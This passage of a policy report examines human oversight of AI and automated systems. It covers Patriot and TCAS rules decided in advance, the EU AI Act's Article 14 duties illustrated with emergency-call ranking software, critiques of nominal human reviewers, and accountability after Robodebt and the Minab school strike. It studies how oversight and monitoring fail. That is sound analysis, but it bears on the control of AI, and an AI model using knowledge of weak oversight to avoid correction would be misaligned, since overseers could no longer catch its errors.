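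ARI's use of Patriot to support the rule is also weak. It cites Hawley for the claim that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but Hawley's report gives no such figure. The RAF's inquiry put it at about a minute, so the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still killed two allies. ARI accepts that people also need training and displays that show why the machine made its recommendation. Its rule would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which might well include Patriot, and operational commanders could waive it for other systems as long as Congress was notified. The minimum might still be useful as a legal signal that fully autonomous attacks need a special reason.

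Of these approaches, the market halt transfers best to other decisions. An organisation can pause without knowing immediately whether the adviser is right, and it can do so on any subject for which it can define a measurable trigger. A ministry could hold every recommendation that relies on a source less than a day old. A military command could stop adding targets to its list when staff are approving them faster than they can open the evidence. Unlike the Chicago pause, these pauses would need to last long enough for a person to investigate.

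### Deciding in advance

All three systems depend on decisions that people made long before the emergency. Exchanges chose their thresholds, aviation authorities decided that TCAS takes priority, and Patriot's developers wrote the criteria for recognising a missile. Deciding in advance does not guarantee a good decision. Patriot's criteria were too broad even though people had years to narrow them, and the crew had one minute to discover the problem. An organisation that delegates a decision to a rule should therefore examine the rule as carefully as it would the decision itself.

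It also has to choose what happens if nobody responds. For a cabinet or a boarding operation, the safe default is usually to wait. In the air, waiting can be dangerous, because two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop and a Patriot crew that holds fire may be facing a real missile. People can prepare a conditional default for such cases. For example, a battery might fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile only if it has working links to headquarters and all the current identification codes. The battery that shot down the Tornado met neither condition. This default would have saved the Tornado's crew, but another battery's crew might die if an enemy jammed their radio links.

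People may also exploit or evade a known rule. If every payment above $1 million triggers a review, officials can split a payment in two. ARI warns that adversaries can manipulate a predictable military system. An enemy who knows that conflicting sources stop a strike might make the sources conflict on purpose. Armed forces can keep the exact triggers secret, but the people who apply them still need to know them well.

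Rules can also direct limited attention to the right cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses. No lives depended on the grades, and the workshops did not measure whether the preferred methods caught more errors. Still, an officer with 15 seconds per recommendation would probably do better to spend two minutes on one doubtful case in eight, provided someone reliable chooses the doubtful cases.

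### Rehearsal and the loss of skill

The Tupolev's crew had been trained on TCAS, but according to BFU, none of them had taken part in simulator exercises that rehearse a whole flight as a team. The Boeing's pilots did such exercises regularly. This difference may not explain the collision, because the Boeing's crew also faced an easier choice, with no controller contradicting TCAS. But a team that had practised with contradictory instructions would have had a better chance of deciding before the flight which one to follow.

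Hawley criticises the Army for "rote drills" that taught Patriot crews to complete a procedure but not to question what they saw. He recommends training operators on difficult cases that show them when to trust the system and when to check it. Simulators help, but they cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene.

Ordinary work gives people too little practice at finding errors. If an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 20 a day for 250 days, the officer will meet about five errors a year. Adding one known error to every 50 recommendations would provide another 100. Airport security similarly uses software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. An organisation must be sure to remove such test cases before anyone acts on them, since a simulated attack in the live computers caused the nuclear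 false alarm of 1979.

People also lose skills they no longer use. Hawley notes that operators who mainly monitor a system are slower to notice a problem and regain control, and that pilots who rely heavily on automation can lose basic flying proficiency. The effect may extend to experts who use AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the decline.

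More automation can therefore require more training. Officials could handle some cases without the adviser each month and compare their results with its recommendations. This would take time and sometimes reduce accuracy, and managers under pressure would be tempted to cancel it first. But a pause is useful only if somebody can do the work during it. Thousands of traders still know how to value a share after a market halt, whereas a ministry that has let an adviser write every forecast for five years may have nobody left who can write one.

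## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a single duty of human oversight on every system the Act classes as high-risk, whether the system grades exams, screens job applicants or dispatches ambulances. Aviation authorities and stock exchanges, by contrast, wrote rules for one kind of machine at a time. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they did not change the article's wording, but they postponed the duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

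### What Article 14 requires

The Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mostly concerns how the provider builds the system. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use, but does not define the word. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, such as an on-screen warning, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as review by a second reader.

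Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here are for software that ranks emergency calls by urgency.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice faults | Know that it does badly when callers whisper |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low rank does not prove a call can wait |
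| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80" is a probability or a score |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Move a call to the top of the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch to manual ranking without losing the waiting calls |

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each output. Oversight by a dispatcher who watches the ranking and steps in when something looks wrong can satisfy Article 14, even though this puts the dispatcher "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

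Clause (b) is one of the few legal provisions that name a psychological bias, but it requires little. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a page in the manual might be enough. Knowing about the bias does not show overseers which suggestions are wrong. The experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammogram experiment presumably knew that AI tools make mistakes, but wrong suggestions still made them less accurate. The list covers two of the four conditions for effective oversight, knowledge and the power to act, but not whether the overseer is alert or wants to find errors.

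Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But this rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could cover many of the uses the rule seems meant to protect against.

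### Logs, instructions, staff and explanations

Overseers depend on several other duties in the Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and the oversight measures.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious enough risk. But the deployer may organise its own staff and resources, and the article sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of cases per person.

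The 2026 amendments weakened a more general duty to train staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The amendments did not change the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

Under Article 86, people who believe a decision has significantly harmed them have the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements, according to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. These explanations cover the procedure and the decision, so they may reveal little about why the software gave a particular score.

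### Who must do what when the software ranks a call

Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. These systems are included because they make decisions in very critical situations for people's life and health, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, published by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), reports that the use of AI in emergency call centres is growing fast.

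Suppose all the duties are in force and a city's emergency centre has bought software that listens to calls and ranks them. A man who is having a stroke calls for help, and his speech is slurred. The software ranks him 14th of 15 because most callers who sounded like him in the training data were drunk.

| When | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Provider | Build in the override, the stop function and the logs; describe known weaknesses in the instructions |
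| Before | Emergency centre | Check that the system is in the EU database; train overseers and give them authority; inform staff |
| During | Dispatcher | Watch for wrong rankings and overrule them |
| During | Dispatcher or shift leader | Stop the software if it malfunctions |
| After | Emergency centre | Keep the logs; report a serious incident immediately to the provider, then to the authorities; explain the decision if the man asks |

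Overruling the software is the main duty that a person can fulfil in seconds, but they need a reason to do it. A call-taker who spoke to the man may have heard him say that his arm was numb, and can move him up the list at once. A dispatcher who sees only the ranked list doesn't have this information and will look at the man's call among the last. Reading all 15 summaries at ten seconds each would take two and a half minutes, while the most urgent caller waits.

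The centre can reduce this problem before the call, for example by deciding to use the higher rank whenever the call-taker and the software disagree. That would save the man but also cause some unnecessary ambulance trips, and too many of those would leave no ambulance for somebody else. Stopping the software also takes only a second, but this is safe only if the dispatchers can still rank calls by hand.

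Article 26 also requires the centre to tell people that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but does not specify when or how. A public notice would make more sense than telling a parent who is calling because their child has stopped breathing.

### Exclusions, emergencies and postponed dates

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use its own version of Maven or Patriot without following Article 14, and a government could do the same with an AI system for nuclear warnings. The exclusion depends on the use, so the same image-recognition software could fall under the Act if a civilian police force used it.

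The duty would probably not cover a cabinet's AI adviser either. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that help public authorities decide whether a particular person is eligible for a benefit, but it does not appear to cover advice on whether the benefit should exist. For example, human oversight would be required when an official uses AI to refuse one family a fuel subsidy, but apparently not when ministers use it in deciding to abolish the subsidy for everyone.

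Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into service for a limited time before it has completed the usual conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The authority can do this for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life and health. In an emergency such as a sudden flood, civil protection or law enforcement authorities may start using a system first and request permission without undue delay. If the national authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

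Human oversight is still required under this derogation, because the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, including Article 14. In urgent cases, however, it reaches that conclusion after people have already relied on the system. If a ranking has already sent an ambulance to the wrong street, the centre cannot undo the delay by discarding the ranking.

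The 2026 amendments changed the dates more than the duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

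artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date for explanations, which the amendments did not postpone. The right may still be hard to use before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then, and a deployer could argue that it has none.

Systems already in service before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, or until August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. An emergency centre that starts using its software in November 2027 could therefore have up to 32 months longer to comply than one that waits until January 2028. Other centres can buy the same model later and also be exempt, provided that its design stays the same. This rewards public bodies for buying early, before anyone has to show that people can oversee the system.

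Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard describes in detail how to meet a legal requirement, and a provider that follows it can presume that it complies. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, but in July 2026 the European Union still described the standards as delayed. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still in draft in May, when *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* appeared with a section on emergency calls. The effect of the oversight standard will depend largely on whether it requires tests of how many errors overseers catch or only a list of buttons and warnings.

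### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that this approach is mistaken. His argument has four premises:

1. The policies assume that people can find and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt flawed systems.
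4. When a system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

He concludes that individual oversight should not be the main safeguard. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". The paper uses "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safer than it is.

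The AI Act does not rely solely on the assumption about people's abilities. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data.

The evidence that people oversee AI badly is strong, though less absolute than Green's conclusion suggests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. They followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Improving the system helped more than having a person check it. With the fair system, the professionals' choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected those choices.

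The professionals may not have been careless. Suppose that software recommends 60% of male applicants and 45% of equally qualified women. A reviewer who sees five of each will typically find three men and two women recommended, which looks normal. Among 1,000 of each, the software recommends 600 men and 450 women, a gap that anyone who counts will notice. Spending more time on a single file would not reveal this pattern.

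Blomberg and colleagues (2021) reported in *JAMA Network Open* on a large trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, where software listened to calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half of these calls, chosen at random. They recognised 93% of the confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert and 91% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts. The trial tested whether the software helps dispatchers, not whether dispatchers correct its errors, but it shows that an emergency service can measure how well dispatchers and software work together instead of assuming that they do.

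Green's claim that oversight makes flawed systems acceptable is harder to test, because a test would have to compare similar agencies with and without an oversight rule. There is at least a legal incentive to add a nominal human reviewer, since, as Wilson and colleagues point out, some EU data-protection rights apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A reviewer who approves everything could therefore deprive people of those rights. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

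*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes the risk of misplaced blame with the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Clinicians and patients, for instance, may take the blame for a failure caused by opaque software. The AI Act partly addresses this by placing its duties on providers and deployers rather than the individual overseer. But it does not stop an emergency centre from disciplining a dispatcher who failed to notice the 14th call on the list.

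### Evidence before adoption

Green wants institutional oversight, rather than human oversight, to be the central safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It would then have to open this justification to public review and get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

The emergency centre could produce such evidence by replaying 100 calls that the software had ranked wrongly, mixed with 900 that it had ranked correctly. If dispatchers moved 60 of the 100 up the list, the true rate at which they correct such errors would probably be between 50% and 70%.

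A low catch rate alone would not be a reason to reject the software, because dispatchers also make mistakes without it. Suppose dispatchers working alone misjudge 30 of every 1,000 urgent calls, and the software misjudges 40. If dispatchers catch half of the software's errors and add none of their own, 20 remain, and the city is better off using the software. If they catch only a fifth, 32 remain, and the city is slightly worse off. Nobody can know which is true without testing the dispatchers and the software together.

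The Act does part of what Green proposes. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the systems in Annex III, and the assessment must include their plans for human oversight. But the Act does not explicitly require them to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and it does not make adoption depend on a public vote or hearing. The European Union's amending regulation indicates that, of the systems in Annex III, outside bodies assess only the biometric ones, so the provider of the emergency software would assess its own product.

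Green's approach would take time and money, and an agency that wants a system may design an easy test for it. Public review is also difficult when the details would help criminals. These problems justify using independent testers and keeping some details confidential, but not skipping the test.

### Oversight by more than one person

The EDPS agrees that adding a person does not in itself improve decisions, but it tries to improve oversight rather than replace it. It calls oversight meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the decisions. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, since an organisation has to measure the decisions to know whether they improved.

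The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over a case it cannot handle. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's National Health Service used to assess patients. A regulator's report in 2018 described cases in which the tool failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, and one in which it suggested "hysteria" to a woman with a breast lump. The EDPS wants systems to show their confidence level and pass unclear cases to a person. The emergency software could flag the man's call because the numb arm he mentioned conflicts with his low rank. The dispatcher would then have to check perhaps three calls instead of 15, although the software would still not flag mistakes it made with high confidence.

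Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that depends less on the individual overseer. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Dispatchers at a call centre with good training and a manual procedure might be able to take over, even if they rarely detect a wrong ranking.

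The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. At the real-time layer, the dispatcher corrects individual rankings. At the systemic layer, developers and managers study results over days or weeks and change the software, the staff's tasks or the organisation. At the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts, for instance by requiring the provider to retrain the model.

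Like Green's institutional oversight, this spreads the work beyond one person, but it does not require public approval before adoption. Gaube and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and that in some settings people may be unable to provide it. Their template helps an organisation record who monitors what, but even completing it carefully may not help a centre catch more errors.

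The systemic layer may be the most useful one for emergency calls because it does not have to work in seconds. Replaying 20 low-ranked calls a day at five minutes each would take a senior dispatcher an hour and 40 minutes. If the software had misranked 1% of such calls, the dispatcher would hear roughly six errors a month. Choosing some recordings because the caller's speech was slurred would probably reveal the stroke problem sooner. The centre should also keep the logs for longer than the six-month minimum where data-protection law allows, since an error that happens twice a year might otherwise appear in them only once.

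## Who answers afterwards: the inquiries into Robodebt and the Minab strike

The AI Act requires logs and oversight plans, but these help after a failure only if somebody has a duty to explain it and somebody else has the power to ask questions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. When a minister answers to parliament, for example, the minister is the actor and parliament is the forum, which can vote the minister out.

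Much of what people call accountability lacks one of these elements. A newspaper can question and condemn an army, but the army has no duty to answer. An army that publishes a long account of its mistake but takes no questions from outsiders has been transparent without being accountable.

### Why blame misses its target

In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that each can truthfully point to someone else. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a further difficulty, the responsibility gap. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either.

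Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that height lost control. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them poorly prepared to take over.

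### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used a fixed formula and did not learn from data, so anyone could have predicted its errors with simple arithmetic, and there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had their income for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

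| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Supposed debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The errors do not cancel out, because the average is too low for the months when she worked, and she claimed nothing in those months. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Students are a clear example, because the academic year and the tax year do not line up.

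People who received a notice had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme. Elish's crumple zone is normally an operator, but the people harmed here had no part in running the system.

### Warnings inside the government

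The Department of Human Services designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. In November 2014, Social Services received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Law Society Journal, the inquiry found no evidence that Social Services told Human Services about the advice at the time. In January 2015, Human Services told its minister, Marise Payne, in a brief that the law might have to change. The scheme began that year without a change in the law.

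By 2017 the criticism was public. Whiteford warned about averaging that year, but told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and published a report in April. It did not mention whether averaging was lawful. Social Services had given the Ombudsman newer legal advice, which contradicted the advice of 2014 and cited no legislation or case law, according to Lawyers Weekly. (Lawyers Weekly dates this advice to September 2017, which can't be right if it influenced a report from April.)

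An administrative tribunal also ruled against averaging in many individual cases. But the scheme continued until 2019 (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). In Bovens's terms, the Ombudsman was a forum that could ask questions but did not get honest answers. The tribunal could pass judgement, but only on one person's debt at a time. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, in a test case that took less than a year. Most of the delay came before anyone took the legal question to a court that could bind the government.

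### What the inquiries found, and what followed

A new Australian government launched a royal commission into Robodebt in August 2022. Royal commissions in Australia can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and demand documents. The government produced over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and 115 witnesses testified. The commission concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

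The Robodebt Royal Commission could expose what happened and judge it, but it could not punish anyone. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed section, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC initially declined to investigate them, but reversed that decision after an independent inspector found fault with how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

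In March 2026 NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, summarises what they did in her statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

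The NACC did not refer either of them for criminal charges, a decision one victim called "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). It had heard 39 witnesses in private, partly to avoid prejudicing any later prosecutions. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that the law gave the NACC more freedom to hold public hearings than it used.

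The other four people included Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, wrote that this cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. The case illustrates the problem of many hands, since a minister relied on his departments, one department misled the other, and two inquiries into the same events judged the minister differently. Corruption is also a narrow test, because someone can seriously neglect to check a proposal without being corrupt.

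In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay or cancel the debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation. The plaintiffs appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. Split equally among the more than 440,000 people affected, that would be at most about A$1,080 each.

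The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total at about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is refunded and cancelled debts that the government had no right to claim. Taxpayers bore the cost, and the officials who designed and approved the scheme paid none of it.

| Event | Date | Time since the legal advice of November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
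| Federal Court finds the scheme unlawful | November 2019 | 5 years |
| First settlement | November 2020 | 6 years |
| Royal commission reports | July 2023 | 8 years 8 months |
| Second settlement | September 2025 | 10 years 10 months |
| Corruption findings | March 2026 | 11 years 4 months |

### Answers about Minab

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school in Minab, which an outdated record had listed as a military site. The Los Angeles Times reports that a full inquiry began in March 2026 and that by September officials had been describing it as nearly complete for several months. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom and ordered the inquiry, promised Congress transparency in May. In July, President Trump told Fox News that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

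Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a first public demand from lawmakers on 13 July. On 8 October more than 70 Democrats sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with questions about civilian casualties. Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that the report would appear after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. In late November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published anything.

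A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a House committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it can delay the deadline by continuing to work on the report. Counting the days from the strike would prevent this.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission wrote that the failure to verify the school as a target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, though international courts might eventually use it as evidence, according to the Hindustan Times. The chances of that are limited because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International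 Criminal Court. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", as quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but this did not explain how the school got onto the target list.

Palantir said it is not responsible for the data in Maven. That may well be correct under its contracts, since people familiar with them said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. But reporters could not compel the company to say more than it chose to. The Pentagon, as Palantir's customer, could question the company, but it has just made Maven a permanent program and has its own interest in the software's reputation.

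| Response | What it supplies | Missing element |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inquiry | Evidence from the people involved | A judgement that outsiders can see, and known consequences |
| Letters from lawmakers | A forum that asks questions | The explanation |
| UN mission | A public judgement | Consequences |
| Palantir's statement | A short explanation | A forum that can question the company |

Publishing the Pentagon's report would supply the explanation, but perhaps not the other parts of accountability. The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone attack killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The Army's inquiry into that attack examined the facts and not possible wrongdoing. It recommended no disciplinary action, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. An official said the Army would have rethought this approach if there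 had been evidence of malfeasance. A wounded officer who had filed a complaint with Congress called for an outside investigation because he thought the military could not investigate itself.

### Felt responsibility when software narrows the choice

The prospect of blame can influence a decision only if people feel that the decision is theirs. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested how this feeling changes when software removes some of the options. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the screen then showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, either all six were available or an AI system had greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

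In the first nine flights, the AI system always left the right action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also decided faster and crashed less often. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six options.

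The abstract states that participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between those with one option and those with six. The finding about people's own responsibility is clearer.

It seems encouraging that two options were enough for people to feel responsible. But an organisation could preserve that feeling without giving people much control, by offering one sensible option and one absurd one. The paper warns against such pseudo-choices and considers it unreasonable to hold the overseer responsible for them. An overseer in that position might still sincerely accept the blame, which would make it easier for the organisation to use them as a crumple zone.

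Participants could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions. The paper suggests this was because rejection could not save the drone. The participants were online volunteers with no real drone or career at stake, so an officer under orders may react differently.

### Can later blame improve a decision made in minutes?

There is some evidence that accountability can make people check automated advice more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding students accountable for their reaction times did not have this benefit. An army that judges its staff by how many targets they produce is therefore unlikely to get more careful checks,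 however strictly it holds them to account.

People also need a check they can complete in the time available. An officer with five minutes can open a recent satellite image, but one with ten seconds can only choose the option that would be easier to defend if it turned out to be wrong.

Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong. Acting on wrong advice would do 10 units of harm, and refusing right advice would do 3. The expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for acting and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for refusing, so the officer should refuse. But suppose superiors assign blame equal to the harm, and halve it if the officer did what the system recommended. The expected blame is then 1.5 for acting and 2.1 for refusing, so the officer is personally safer acting on the recommendation. Penalties ten times as harsh would raise these figures to 15 and 21, and the officer would still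 have the same reason to follow the recommendation.

Harsher punishment therefore doesn't help unless the organisation also stops treating obedience as an excuse. It would probably do more good to hold accountable the people who had weeks or years to think about the consequences, such as those who set the deadline for the target list, cut the civilian-harm teams or left the school's record uncorrected.

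Robodebt's officials had plenty of time, and two of them used it to mislead others. People who expect blame for an old mistake have a reason to hide it. Penalties for concealing an error should therefore be clearly heavier than penalties for reporting one late.

### Arrangements before the next failure

An organisation can decide in advance who will answer for each part of a decision. At a minimum, one named person should be responsible for the AI adviser, another for the data it uses, and a third for the deadline. If someone had been responsible for the Minab record, the analyst who noticed the school in 2019 would have had somebody to tell. But a responsible person who cannot spend money or suspend the system will take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. People also retire and change jobs, so the Robodebt royal commission recommended a clear power to investigate former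 heads of agencies and a way to discipline them.

Records matter as well, but Robodebt had hundreds of thousands of them, and the harder problem was getting the right one to somebody who would act on it. The royal commission recommended that when a proposal goes to ministers, any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law should go with it. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Either rule might have brought the November 2014 advice to light before the scheme began.

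The commission also recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An expert could have found Robodebt's error in an afternoon. Experts would learn far less from the inner workings of a language model, so investigators would need to know which version gave the advice and see its inputs and full answers. A system log from November 2014, if kept only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, would have been deleted more than seven years before the royal commission began.

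Protected refusal means that nobody loses their job or career prospects for rejecting a recommendation in good faith, and that refusing takes no more paperwork than agreeing. A refusal could send the target to a second reviewer, with an exception for immediate threats, since commanders could reasonably object that an operation cannot work if every officer can stop it. An organisation should also check what happened to the people who refused. If staff reviewed 1,000 doubtful recommendations and nobody refused any, they probably do not trust the protection.

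Inquiries should start automatically, so that the people under investigation cannot decide whether to have one. In aviation, international rules already require the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, normally with a preliminary report after 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. These investigations aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame, which makes it easier for witnesses to speak openly. German investigators took about 22 months to investigate the Überlingen collision. In a separate case, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company in 2007, holding people above the controller on duty responsible.

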